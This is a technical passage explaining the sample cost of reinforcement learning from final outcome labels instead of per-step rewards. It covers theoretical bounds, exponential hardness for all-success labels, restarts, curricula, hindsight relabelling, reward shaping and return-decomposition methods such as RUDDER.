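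### Why state-action coverage is enough

The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. A learned reward may be too high early in an episode and too low later, leaving the total correct. In the two-step example, suppose the learner overestimates A's reward by 0.3 at step 1 and underestimates it by 0.3 at step 2. The totals for AA and BB are then correct, but the total for AB is 0.3 too high and BA's is 0.3 too low. With coin-toss data, the mistake shows up in half of the episodes.

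Jia and colleagues' *change-of-trajectory-measure lemma* generalises this observation. Given the current state, the path that led to it does not affect what happens next. If the accumulated error on arrival at a common state varied between recorded episodes, the rest of the episode could not reliably cancel it, and many totals would be wrong. Accurate totals therefore require the accumulated error at each common state to be almost constant across episodes.

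The learner's reward estimates can still be off by a constant at each step. If it overestimates both actions' rewards by 0.3 at step 1 and underestimates both by 0.3 at step 2, the errors cancel in every episode's total, so the learner can't detect them from final labels. They are harmless because every policy goes through both steps.

States where the accumulated error does vary must be rare in the data, and the target policy visits them at most C times as often as the data policy did. The proof applies this factor state by state and does not use the ratio for a whole episode. The lemma bounds the average squared error in the total under the target policy by H³C times its value in the data, ignoring constants and logarithms.

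The argument holds only if a single policy produced all the recordings and chose each action from the current state alone. The recordings of AA and BB, for example, could come from pooling one policy that always chooses A with another that always chooses B. Each action appears in half of the episodes at each step, so C is 2, but the learner cannot work out the value of AB from any number of such recordings. The coefficient alone is therefore not a reliable guide when logs from several policies are pooled.

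The guarantee also weakens when the state includes the full history. In a language model that picks one token at a time, the state is all the text so far, so the last state contains almost the entire episode. Jia and colleagues note that state-action coverage then essentially reduces to trajectory coverage.

### The price of one label in place of H rewards

Ren and Xie pinned down the offline cost more precisely, with step rewards between 0 and 1 and returns between 0 and H. Their algorithm, Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic (OPAC), starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random and then repeats two steps:

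1. **Evaluate the current policy pessimistically.** OPAC searches for a set of step rewards and a value function at the same time. It penalises rewards that don't add up to the recorded labels, and values that differ from the step's reward plus the value of the next state. (It first subtracts the mismatch that random transitions would cause anyway.) Subject to those penalties, it picks the combination that makes the current policy look worst compared with the recorded actions.
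2. **Improve the policy.** In each state, OPAC multiplies the probability of each action by exp(value/η), where η controls the size of the change, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

After K rounds, OPAC picks one of its K policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

Pessimism matters because the data barely constrain the value of an action that the recorded policy rarely took. A learner that relied on overly high estimates would favour such actions without evidence that they are good. OPAC uses the lowest value consistent with the data, so it needs good coverage of only the best policy.

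If the candidate sets contain the true rewards and suitable value functions, OPAC's policy falls short of the best by at most about H²√(C/n), so about H⁴C/ε² episodes are enough to get within ε. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can do better than order H⁴/ε² in general, even when C is at most 2. Their proof uses the fixed chain also used in the running example, so the difficulty doesn't come from exploration or unknown dynamics. They cite an earlier lower bound of H³/ε² for per-step rewards and conclude that learning from a single label requires a factor of H more episodes.

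A rough calculation on the chain shows how much of the extra data needed depends on the noise in the labels. To lose no more than ε over H steps, a learner must detect differences of about ε/H at each step. By the previous section's formula, the number of episodes needed to detect a difference D with coin-toss data is about 4/D² times the variance of the feedback. Substituting D = ε/H gives about 4H²/ε² times the variance.

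| Feedback on the chain | Largest variance | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each step, between 0 and 1 | 1/4 | H²/ε² |
| Sum of H independently noisy rewards | H/4 | H³/ε² |
| Either 0 or H, with the return as its average | H²/4 | H⁴/ε² |

The last row describes a pass-or-fail label whose chance of passing is proportional to the return. Ren and Xie's model permits such labels. On the chain, the H⁴ rate arises only when labels are about this noisy. Using the sum of the step rewards as the label reduces the data needed by a factor of H.

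The table also shows that the chain needs only H²/ε² episodes with per-step rewards, so the H³/ε² bound must come from harder problems of another kind. The single extra factor of H therefore comes from comparing two different worst cases. On the chain, a final label requires H times as much data as per-step rewards if it adds up independent noise, and H² times as much if it is pass-or-fail.

Ren and Xie's upper and lower bounds match only if one ignores the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, values and policies. The running example has 2ᴴ possible patterns of right choices, which makes this logarithm proportional to H. So OPAC's guarantee for the example is closer to H⁵/ε², although simple averaging achieves the rates in the table.

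### Preferences in place of scores

OPAC can learn from pairwise preferences if it fits the step rewards by logistic regression on the comparisons. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. Ren and Xie show that the main term in the error depends on H and C as before, but is multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model.

Those constants can be large. When the judge's sensitivity γ is 1, the error bound that Jia and colleagues prove for preferences contains the factor e^(2V), where V is the largest possible return. This factor is about 7 when V is 1 and about 485 million when V is 10. They regard the exponential dependence as a basic property of the Bradley–Terry model, not a weakness of their proof. A judge who almost always prefers the better of two episodes gives the same answer whether the gap is 10 points or 11, so we learn almost nothing about the size of the gap from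 the comparison. Preferences can replace scores without much more data only if many comparisons are close enough for the judge to be unsure.

### When the learner gathers its own data

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that starts with no data and must explore. It replaces the coverage of a given dataset with *coverability*, the best coverage coefficient that any fixed data distribution could achieve for all the policies under consideration. For returns between 0 and 1, its algorithm needs at most about H³/ε² episodes, multiplied by the coverability and by a measure of how rich the candidate functions are. This bound is about H times the corresponding one for a known algorithm with per-step rewards.

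Unlike OPAC, which is pessimistic, the algorithm is optimistic. In each round, it looks for step rewards and values that fit the data well and predict a high return from the starting state. It then runs H episodes, one for each h from 1 to H, following the resulting policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy afterwards. For consecutive values of h, only one step is controlled by a different policy, so comparing the episodes helps isolate that step's contribution.

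If transitions are deterministic, a simpler version needs no separate reward model. A step's reward then equals the value of the chosen action minus the value of the next state, so the learner can fit these differences directly to the labels. This version runs only one episode per round, but the proven upper bound on the number of episodes it needs grows with H⁴.

The main algorithm has to fit rewards and values jointly. Chen and colleagues show what can go wrong when it doesn't, using a two-step task with one state per step and two candidate reward models.

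| Reward | True model | False model |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, either action | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Step 2, action 1 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Step 2, action 2 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Any episode that ends with action 2 has a total of 0.39 under both models. Suppose the learner has seen only such episodes and breaks the tie in favor of the false model. Action 2 then looks better, so the learner keeps choosing it, and every new label fits both models. One episode ending with action 1 would rule out the false model, because its label would be 0.40 instead of the predicted 0.38. The learner never runs that episode, so it loses 0.01 in every round, however long it trains.

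Joint optimism avoids the trap. Both models fit the data, but the true model predicts 0.40 and the false one only 0.39, so the learner adopts the true model, tries action 1, and sees a label that rules out the false one.

Jia and colleagues could fit the rewards first because their data were already fixed and covered every policy the learner might choose. In online learning, the fitted rewards determine which data the learner collects next, so an early mistake can keep it from collecting the data that would correct that mistake. The example depends on an unlucky tie-break and a learner that never acts at random. Occasional random actions would fix the problem, but in a long task they may take far too long to produce the one informative episode.

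### Comparing the bounds on one scale

These results measure ε on different scales. Ren and Xie let returns range from 0 to H, so their ε is a number of points out of H. Jia et al. and Chen et al. scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so their ε is a fraction of the maximum return. Replacing ε with Hε converts a bound from the first scale to the second and divides the number of episodes by H². The table assumes constant coverage and leaves out constants and logarithms.

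| Setting | As published | With returns between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, per-step rewards, lower bound | H³/ε² | H/ε² |
| Offline, final labels, OPAC and matching lower bound | H⁴/ε² | H²/ε² |
| Offline, final labels, rewards fitted first | H³/ε² | H³/ε² |
| Online, final labels, joint optimism | H³/ε² | H³/ε² |

For a 100-step task and a shortfall of 5% of the maximum return, the first two rows give 40,000 and 4 million episodes. These figures omit constants that could be large, so they are not forecasts. The second is 100 times the first because it includes one more factor of H, the number of steps.

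OPAC's H² is not strictly an improvement on the H³ in the last two rows, because Ren and Xie's assumptions, after rescaling, limit the reward at each step to 1/H of the maximum return. The other two analyses also cover tasks in which a single step can earn the maximum return.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis on the limits of language models, Guo (2026) derives a gap of order n/log n for supervising step-by-step reasoning, provided the steps are not redundant. If n is the number of steps and the gap is the extra data that final labels require, final labels would need about 22 times as much data at 100 steps and 145 times as much at 1,000, ignoring constants, which is somewhat less than one factor of H.

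The running example has a gap of exactly this form when its labels are noise-free. With per-step feedback, one episode reveals every right choice. With final labels, the learner still needs H bits, but each label is a count between 0 and H and carries at most log₂(H + 1) bits, so the learner needs at least H/log₂(H + 1) episodes. The coin-weighing puzzle has the same structure, and its solutions show that a number of episodes proportional to H/log H is enough. This improves on the one-change-at-a-time method, which takes H + 1 episodes.

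The logarithm comes from exact counting, which noise makes impossible. On the chain with noisy rewards, the gap is at least H, and it can be exponential if an episode succeeds only when every step does. A ratio of n/log n can therefore hold under particular assumptions about the steps and the labels, but it does not hold in general when final labels replace step labels.

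## When does a final label make learning exponentially hard?

The moderate difficulty in the previous section depends on the label being a sum of per-step rewards. If the label in the running example is instead 1 when all H choices are right and 0 otherwise, random play succeeds once in 2ᴴ episodes on average, or about once in a million when H = 20.

A success reveals all twenty right choices, but a failure rules out only the sequence tried and gives almost no clue about which choice was wrong. After one failure, the probability that the first choice was right falls from 50% to 49.99995%, whereas in a two-step task it would fall to 33%. Changing one choice at a time solved the additive version in H + 1 episodes, but here it almost always turns one failure into another. A learner that chooses its own sequences and never repeats one needs about 524,000 episodes on average, compared with one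 episode if it had feedback on each step.

### A lower bound for every offline learner

Ren and Xie prove that no offline learner can avoid this cost. In their Theorem 5, the recordings come from a policy that tosses a coin at every step, and the aim is to maximise the probability of success, which is 1 for the best policy. For any learner with n labelled episodes, some pattern of right choices leaves an expected shortfall of at least

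¼ × (1 − n/2ᴴ⁻¹).

With n = 2ᴴ⁻², this equals 1/8. To get within 1/8 of the best policy in the worst case, a learner therefore needs at least 262,144 episodes at H = 20 and about 275 billion at H = 40.

The proof compares two possible patterns, such as all A and all B. Every other sequence fails under both, so the recordings look the same under both patterns unless they contain one of these two sequences, which happens with probability at most 2n/2ᴴ. When the recordings look the same, the learner can only guess, and for at least one of the two patterns it guesses wrong at least half the time. A wrong guess at even one step means the policy doesn't favour the right choice there, so it makes that choice at most half the time and succeeds in at most half of its episodes. Multiplying these two halves by the probability that the recordings look the same gives the bound.

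The true number of episodes needed is higher, because the proof considers only two patterns out of a million. With 262,144 random episodes at H = 20, there is a 78% chance that the recordings contain no success, which leaves the learner with almost no information. Its expected shortfall is therefore about 0.78. Reducing it to 1/8 takes about 2.2 million episodes.

### Why good coverage rescues sums but not products

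The coin-toss data have the same coverage as before, with a state-action coefficient C of 2 at any horizon. That was enough when the label was a sum, because a learner could pool all the episodes that contain a given action. Half of the recorded episodes contain the right choice at step 7, and under a sum, that choice raises the label in all of them. Under the all-success rule, it affects the label only when the other nineteen choices are also right, which happens in one in 524,288 of those episodes. The rest fail whatever the choice at step 7, so pooling them gives the learner almost no information about that choice.

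The change-of-trajectory-measure lemma fails for the same reason. A model that predicts failure for every episode is wrong about roughly one in a million recorded episodes, but it is wrong about every episode of the best policy, so its average squared error is 2²⁰ times larger under that policy. For sums, Ren and Xie use a version of the lemma that limits the corresponding factor to HC, which is 40 here.

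Some pass-or-fail labels are easier to learn from. Suppose a twenty-step episode passes when it contains at least a given number of right choices. The table shows how much one right choice raises the chance of passing under random play, and how many episodes a learner needs before that difference reaches one standard error. The episode counts come from the earlier formula for noisy returns.

| Right choices needed to pass | Random play passes | Gain from one right choice | Episodes needed |
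|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 59% | 17.6 percentage points | about 30 |
| 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 2.2 points | about 165 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.02% | 0.03 points | about 7,600 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.0001% | 0.0002 points | about 1,050,000 |

A final label is useful at almost every step of training when the pass mark stays near the learner's current level, but when the pass mark is far above that level, the label is almost always the same, whatever the learner does.

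### Two coefficients for other aggregation rules

Ren and Xie define two coefficients that measure how much information an aggregation rule destroys. The *reward process coefficient*, κ, concerns the recovery of step rewards from labels. For two candidate sets of step rewards, r and r′, with total outcomes R and R′, it is the largest possible value of

(sum over steps of the average of (r − r′)²) / (average of (R − R′)²),

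where the averages are over the recorded episodes. A large κ means that two candidates can disagree widely about individual steps and still predict nearly the same labels.

In the running example, take two patterns of right choices that differ at k steps. The step rewards differ by 1 at each of those steps, so the numerator is k. Under the all-success rule, the labels differ on only two of the 2ᴴ sequences, so the ratio is k × 2ᴴ⁻¹, or about 10.5 million when H is 20 and the patterns differ at every step. If the label were the sum of the step rewards, the average squared difference between labels would also be k, so the ratio would be 1. Errors that cancel in every total can make κ infinite even for sums, but they are harmless, and the guarantee is the same as for κ = 1. Ren and Xie also prove upper and lower bounds showing that the number of labels needed to recover step rewards grows in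 proportion to κ.

The *Bellman inverse coefficient*, χ, concerns the next stage, in which the learner turns step rewards into values. A Bellman update computes an action's value from the action's reward and the value of what follows. When step rewards are added, a difference in one step's reward changes the computed value by the same amount, so χ is 1. Under the all-success rule, the update multiplies the step's result by the probability of getting every later step right. If that probability is tiny, right and wrong choices have almost the same value.

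When the probability of finishing is always at least v, χ is at most 1/v². If the policy is right with probability p at each of the H remaining steps, χ can be as large as p⁻²ᴴ. For twenty steps, this value is about a trillion when p is 0.5 and about 68 when p is 0.9.

A generalised version of OPAC, the pessimistic algorithm from the previous section, needs a number of episodes that grows roughly with

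(κH²C + χH⁴)/ε²

for outcomes between 0 and 1. The learner has to know the aggregation rule, and the rule must be smooth and must use the value of later steps linearly without amplifying it. The all-success rule has the right form, but its coefficients can be exponential.

A "game over" rule, which stops counting after the first reward that isn't positive, hides information differently. In a ten-step task, rewards of 1, 1 and −1 give a total of 1, and so do ten rewards of 0.1, so a catastrophic failure at step 3 gets the same label as steady progress throughout. Feedback at each step would distinguish the two immediately.

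A large κ doesn't always prevent good decisions. Ren and Xie give an example where the label records only the highest reward, and the last step always earns the maximum. The labels then contain no information about earlier rewards, and κ is infinite. But every policy that stays within the recorded behaviour gets the same outcome, so the learner can choose any of them without doing worse than the others.

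### An exponential gap with only two steps

Final labels can be exponentially worse than step rewards even when the rewards add up. Chen and colleagues prove this with a two-step task whose dynamics the learner knows in advance. The task hides a direction v in d-dimensional space, and the learner has a list of N candidate directions that includes v. At step 1 it picks a direction a, and the next state simply records that pick. Its second action has no effect. The average rewards are

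step 1: ⅓ × (1 + a·v + max(0, a·v − b)),

step 2: ⅓ × (1 − a·v).

The inner product a·v measures how closely the pick a matches v. It equals 1 for the right pick and is at most b < 1 for all the others. Both rewards are *generalised linear* functions, meaning that each applies a known curve to a weighted sum of d features.

A learner that sees the step-2 reward gets useful information from every pick, because that reward falls linearly as a·v rises. Each pick measures v along one direction, and the learner can combine these measurements to estimate v along directions it has never tried. About d²/ε² episodes are enough.

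The two a·v terms in the total cancel, leaving ⅔ + ⅓ × max(0, a·v − b). The total is exactly ⅔ for every wrong pick, however close, and with b = ⅔ it is 7/9 for the right pick. The label is a pass with that probability and a fail otherwise, so the learner has to try candidates one at a time, each several times.

The list can be exponentially long, because a high-dimensional space has room for very many directions that are well separated from one another. The construction allows (3/2)^(d/2) candidates, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ when d is 200. For the same d and an error of 0.1, d²/ε² is 4 million. (Both figures leave out constants.)

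This doesn't contradict the positive result by the same researchers, which is useful only when the coverability is small. Here the coverability is N, because the best policy for each candidate v starts with a different first action. Any fixed dataset must divide its episodes among these N actions, so at least one of them appears in at most 1/N of the episodes. The positive result depends on the number of candidate reward functions only through its logarithm, so that number is not the obstacle. In the all-success chain, by contrast, the coverability is at most 2, and the aggregation rule makes learning exponentially hard.

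### Starting from a policy that sometimes succeeds

Many learners start with a policy that is much better than chance. If a policy succeeds with probability α, it needs about 1/α episodes on average to produce one success. The table shows how this number depends on per-step accuracy under the all-success rule.

| Chance of the right choice at each step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
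|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 80% | 1 in 87 | 1 in 5 billion |
| 90% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 1.2 | 1 in 2.7 |

The wait still grows exponentially with the horizon at any fixed accuracy below 100%, but at 99% it grows slowly enough that a hundred-step task poses no exploration problem.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out the cost for a simplified language model. Only its final layer learns, each prompt has one correct response of N tokens, and the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for anything else. They assume a *margin* γ: some setting of the weights scores each correct next token at least γ above every alternative. If the starting model, usually called the base model, produces the correct response with probability α, a variant of REINFORCE can raise that probability to 1 − ε with about

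(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

reward queries, up to logarithms. In this variant, failed attempts cause no update at all, so a small α means a long wait between updates.

When α shrinks only polynomially with the response length N, so does the learning speed. When the base model is hardly better than picking tokens at random, α is about 1/kᴺ for a vocabulary of k tokens, and the number of queries needed can be exponential in N. A better advantage estimate doesn't avoid this, because the rate is already essentially the best possible under the margin assumption. In simulations, prompts with an initial success probability near zero stayed near zero throughout training on final labels, but improved with process rewards, which check the response after each token. With process rewards, the number of queries grows only linearly with N and depends on how likely the base model is to produce each correct token rather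 than the whole correct response.

A low success rate requires a lot of computation, but it doesn't always require many labels. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts reward labels separately from responses drawn from the model. Its coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the base model. This is roughly the number of responses the base model must produce before a good one turns up by chance. The target policy maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model, and this penalty limits how large the coefficient can get.

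If the reward depends linearly on d features of a response, algorithms that deliberately seek out informative responses can learn from about d²/ε² labels, even when coverage is poor. Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage can still require a lot of computation. In the worst case, an algorithm must either obtain labels for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of responses on the order of the coverage coefficient (with a ceiling that depends on the penalty and on d). Their proof uses a problem with one good response that the base model rarely produces. The algorithm has to search an exponentially large set of policies for one that favours that response, or keep drawing from the base model until the response appears.

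SpannerSampling draws many responses from the base model but obtains rewards only when a pair of responses differs in a way that earlier pairs don't cover. Extra draws therefore require more computation but no more labels. This doesn't help with the all-success chain, where describing every possible pattern exactly would take about one feature per sequence. The number of features, d, is therefore exponential in H, and so is the number of labels.

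Experiments suggest that one success is often not enough when a neural network learns by small updates. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on a puzzle whose right answer can be calculated exactly. When the right action was rare, each run learned it everywhere or not at all. The researchers could predict which by estimating, before training, how many groups of attempts would contain a win for that action. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning it. If one group in a thousand contains a win, reaching 35 takes about 35,000 groups. The learning rate, training method and model size all shifted the figure of 35, but the number of groups containing a win remained the right predictor.

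*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a direct test that used supervised training to raise or lower a model's initial probability of producing a target string. When only the complete string earned a reward, models whose initial probability was too low failed to learn it at all.

### Restarting near the goal

If the starting policy never succeeds, a demonstration can let the learner start partway through a successful episode. Suppose it starts just before the last choice, with all the earlier choices already right. It faces a one-step task and succeeds after two tries on average. Next, it starts one step earlier, guesses that choice, and finishes with the choice it has just learned, which again takes about two tries. Working backwards through all H choices takes about 2H tries, or 40 at H = 20, compared with about a million for random play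 from the start.

Moving the restart point back one step at a time works because each episode then contains only one unknown choice, so the final label has only one possible explanation. Moving back m steps at a time also works, and takes about (H/m) × 2ᵐ tries.

| Steps moved back each time | Tries needed for 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 5 | 128 |
| 10 | 2,048 |
| 20 (no intermediate restarts) | 1,048,576 |

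In this toy problem, a learner with a full demonstration could copy it. Restarts are more useful when the demonstration shows the states but not the actions, or when the learner should end up better than the demonstrator. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) used restarts on a video game in which random play almost never scores. The program started near the end of one human playthrough and moved its starting point back as it mastered each part. It reached a score of 74,500 points, more than any earlier published result.

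Restarts require a simulator or some other way to return to a chosen state. This is easy for a language model because the state is the text so far, and the model can continue from any point in it. Foster and colleagues show that, under an extra assumption about the form of the best policy, an algorithm that explores from partial responses can rely on coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. For twenty coin-toss choices, this would reduce the coverage coefficient from about a million to 2.

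### Building up from easier tasks

A *curriculum* starts with tasks that the learner can sometimes solve and makes them harder as it improves. In the running example, it could begin with an episode of one choice and add another each time the learner masters the current episode. Each extension leaves one unknown choice, so the total is again about 2H tries. By the same arithmetic as in the table, adding five choices at a time is practical, but adding twenty is not.

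Unlike restarts, a curriculum doesn't need a demonstration, but someone has to provide the easier tasks and label them. Here, a label for the first five choices is the same as a checkpoint label. The easier tasks must also teach something that the harder ones need, as the shallower proofs did in Wang, Wang and colleagues' logic puzzles. Short episodes whose right choices differ from those in the harder tasks wouldn't help the learner.

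Lowering the pass mark works in a similar way. A learner that trains to get 10 of 20 choices right, then 15, then 18, gets both passes and failures at each stage, even though every episode is full length.

### Treating a failure as a success at something else

*Hindsight relabelling* applies to tasks with many possible goals. If a robot tries to push a block to one spot but leaves it at another, the episode still shows how to reach the second spot. The learner also stores a copy of the episode with the goal changed to the result it reached and marks that copy as a success, so every episode provides a success at some goal. If the policy takes the goal as an input, what it learns about goals it reached by accident can generalise to the goals it was given.

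Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues introduced the method in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) with a bit-flipping task. The state is a row of n zeros and ones, each action flips one of them, and the learner has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It receives −1 at every step until the two match, so nearly all of its experience carries the same reward. A deep Q-network solved the task only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it solved the task up to 50 bits, where there are about 10¹⁵ possible rows. The researchers also used the method to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects with rewards that indicated only success or failure.

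*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later applied the idea to language models. It changed the instruction to fit the model's answer, then trained the model on the new pair.

Relabelling works only if the learner can tell which goal an episode achieved and knows which goal it will have to reach next time. The bit-flipping task meets both conditions because the learner can see the target row. In the all-success version of the running example, the learner can't see the target. After trying ABBA and failing, it can correctly conclude that ABBA would have succeeded if it had been the right pattern, but it can't use this to work out what the right pattern is.

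## Can per-step credit be recovered from final labels?

A learner that has collected both successes and failures still has to work out which actions caused them. A common approach is to convert each final label into per-step rewards and train on those with an ordinary algorithm. The conversion must not change which policy is best, or the learner will be trained for the wrong task.

### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

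Adding a reward for progress can easily go wrong. In a bicycle example from slides by Klassen (2016), the bicycle loses one point per move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, one move forward and one back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle can collect points forever without arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

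Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards are safe in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds this reward to every move:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the added rewards over an H-step episode are

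[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(s_H)] = Φ(end) − Φ(s₁).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential at the end is always zero, shaping changes every policy's return by −Φ(s₁), so the ranking of policies stays the same. With discounting, the terms cancel in the same way. In the bicycle example, a move back now loses the 3 points that the move forward gained, so going back and forth loses a total of 2 points, as it did originally.

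The same argument applies from any state onwards, so shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by Φ(state) and leaves the advantages unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward, except one that only rescales the original, can make a worse policy look best. The course notes *Reward Shaping* explain that the potential may also depend on the step number when episodes have a fixed length.

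The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. Each action's expected shaped reward then equals its advantage, so the learner only has to look one step ahead. But a learner that knew this value function would already have solved the task. In one of the original tests, on a grid where 80% of moves went as intended, the designers estimated it from the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential added to its initial value estimates. A fixed potential therefore helps by improving the learner's starting estimates, using knowledge that comes from the designer rather than the labels.

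### RUDDER: rewards from changes in a prediction

*Return decomposition* gets per-step rewards from the labels by training a model to predict each episode's return and then dividing the prediction among the steps. Efroni and colleagues' least-squares estimate is one version. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, introduced the idea with a different one:

1. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, reads each finished episode in order. After every step, it predicts the final return from everything up to that point.
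2. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction from just before the step to just after it.
3. If the last prediction differs from the label, the algorithm adds the difference as a correction at the end, so the new rewards add up exactly to the label.
4. The policy trains on the new rewards and produces more episodes, which in turn train the network. The algorithm stores episodes with surprising returns and replays those with large prediction errors more often.

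The table applies this to the four-step episode from the first section, in which only the second choice was wrong. It assumes an ideal predictor and a policy that chooses by coin toss at each step.

| | Start | Step 1, right | Step 2, wrong | Step 3, right | Step 4, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, label is the sum | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| New reward | | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
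| Prediction, every step must succeed | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New reward | | +0.0625 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 |

(The starting prediction is the same in every episode, and RUDDER includes it in the first step's reward.) Under both rules, only the wrong choice receives a negative reward. However, the network can learn the predictions in the third row only from data that include successes, and random play rarely produces successes in long episodes. Return decomposition assigns credit within behaviour the learner has already found, so the learner must still explore to find successes.

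Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the new rewards and the original label have the same optimal policies, however poor the predictions are, because each episode's total reward is unchanged. With perfect predictions, the expected sum of future rewards is zero after any action. The learner can then rank the actions in a state by their average immediate reward, without waiting for the end of the episode or passing values backwards.

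"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" criticises potential-based shaping for leaving the original late reward in place. But if the potential were the current policy's exact value function, the last shaping term would cancel that reward on average, and the expected future reward would again be zero. The important difference in practice is that RUDDER learns its predictions from the labels.

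If a game displays the running score, the network that predicts the return can rely on the last screen alone and ignore the earlier actions that earned the points. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they feed the network the changes between consecutive steps, so no single input contains the accumulated score. They chose a network with memory because its errors at neighbouring steps tend to be similar and cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. A network that predicted from each state separately would produce many false jumps between predictions, and each jump would become a false reward.

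### How slow is learning from a delayed reward?

The RUDDER paper says that the number of updates temporal-difference (TD) learning needs grows exponentially with the delay. This seems to contradict the earlier chain example, in which the final reward took about H/a episodes to reach the first of H states, where a is the learning rate.

Their proof concerns the size of the first update. In the 100-state chain with a learning rate of 0.1, the first state receives its first update in episode 100, of only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the reward. Later updates are far larger because the value estimates for the states ahead have by then reached most of their final values, so learning the first state's value still takes time linear in the horizon.

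Learning does take exponentially many episodes if the learning rate shrinks as 1/i at the i-th update, a case for which Arjona-Medina and colleagues cite earlier work. Each estimate is then a plain average of all its past targets, including the many near-zero ones from before the reward arrived. On the chain, this takes roughly eᴴ episodes, or more than 100 million for only twenty steps. They also distinguish a learner that always follows the same path from the general case, in which paths vary at random. Learning can be much slower when paths vary, since a particular state may rarely come up, but a tiny first update doesn't mean that it takes exponentially many episodes.

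Their other claim concerns Monte Carlo learning, which updates every state's estimate towards the full return. Noise in a late reward affects the estimate for every earlier state that can lead to it. The number of those states can grow exponentially with the delay at first, then linearly once nearly all reachable states are affected. Exponential growth in the number of noisy estimates doesn't mean that the variance of any one of them is exponential. In the running example, which has one state per step, the number grows linearly from the start.

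In experiments, RUDDER learned significantly faster than all the methods it was compared with on three small tasks with long-delayed rewards. One was a grid in which the learner could defuse a time bomb for a large but uncertain reward at the end. Each move towards the bomb carried a small penalty, and each move away earned a small bonus. RUDDER's advantage over a TD method grew exponentially with the distance to the bomb. Part of that advantage probably comes from exploration. Once the TD learner has learned to move away, it reaches the bomb only through a series of random moves, and the chance of this falls exponentially with distance.

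The results on 52 Atari games were more modest. Adding RUDDER to PPO, the critic-based method described earlier, gave a higher final score in 29 games and a lower one in 23, a split that could easily arise by chance. The combination learned faster in 32 games and slower in 20. The improvement was considerable in four games the researchers picked for their delayed rewards, such as Bowling, where the predictor moved reward to the actions that steered the ball. The researchers warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are not delayed, that its network struggles with very long sequences, and that it can create false rewards.

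### Fitting step rewards to the total

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, return to least squares. They assume the label is approximately a sum of step rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action, and they train a neural network to estimate those rewards. Fitting one label from a thousand-step episode would take a thousand evaluations of the network. To save computation, they pick K of the episode's H steps at random, add up the estimated rewards for those steps and multiply by H/K. In a four-step episode with a label of 3, the method might pick steps 1 and 3, double the sum of their estimated rewards and compare the result with 3.

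The sampling also changes what the network learns. On average, the new loss equals the ordinary least-squares loss plus

H² × (variance of the estimated rewards within the episode) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(H − 1)).

The extra term penalises rewards that vary from step to step. It disappears when K equals H. When K is 1, the best solution is *uniform redistribution*, in which the reward for a state-action pair is the average return of the episodes that contain it, divided by H. In the four-step example with random play, that gives 2.5/4 = 0.625 for a right choice and 1.5/4 = 0.375 for a wrong one. This ranks the two choices correctly, but the gap between them is a quarter of its true size. The main experiments use K = 64 and H = 1,000, which makes the weight on the penalty about 1.5% of its value at K = 1.

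Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and only the total reward shown at the end. Over 30 runs per task, it generally learned faster and ended with better policies than RUDDER and uniform redistribution. It also beat a version without the variance penalty on most tasks. The penalty suits these tasks because a body that runs steadily earns similar rewards at most steps. It would poorly suit a task like Osband and colleagues' umbrella test, where only one decision matters. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) instead cuts each episode in two and derives step rewards from the difference between the returns it assigns to the parts.

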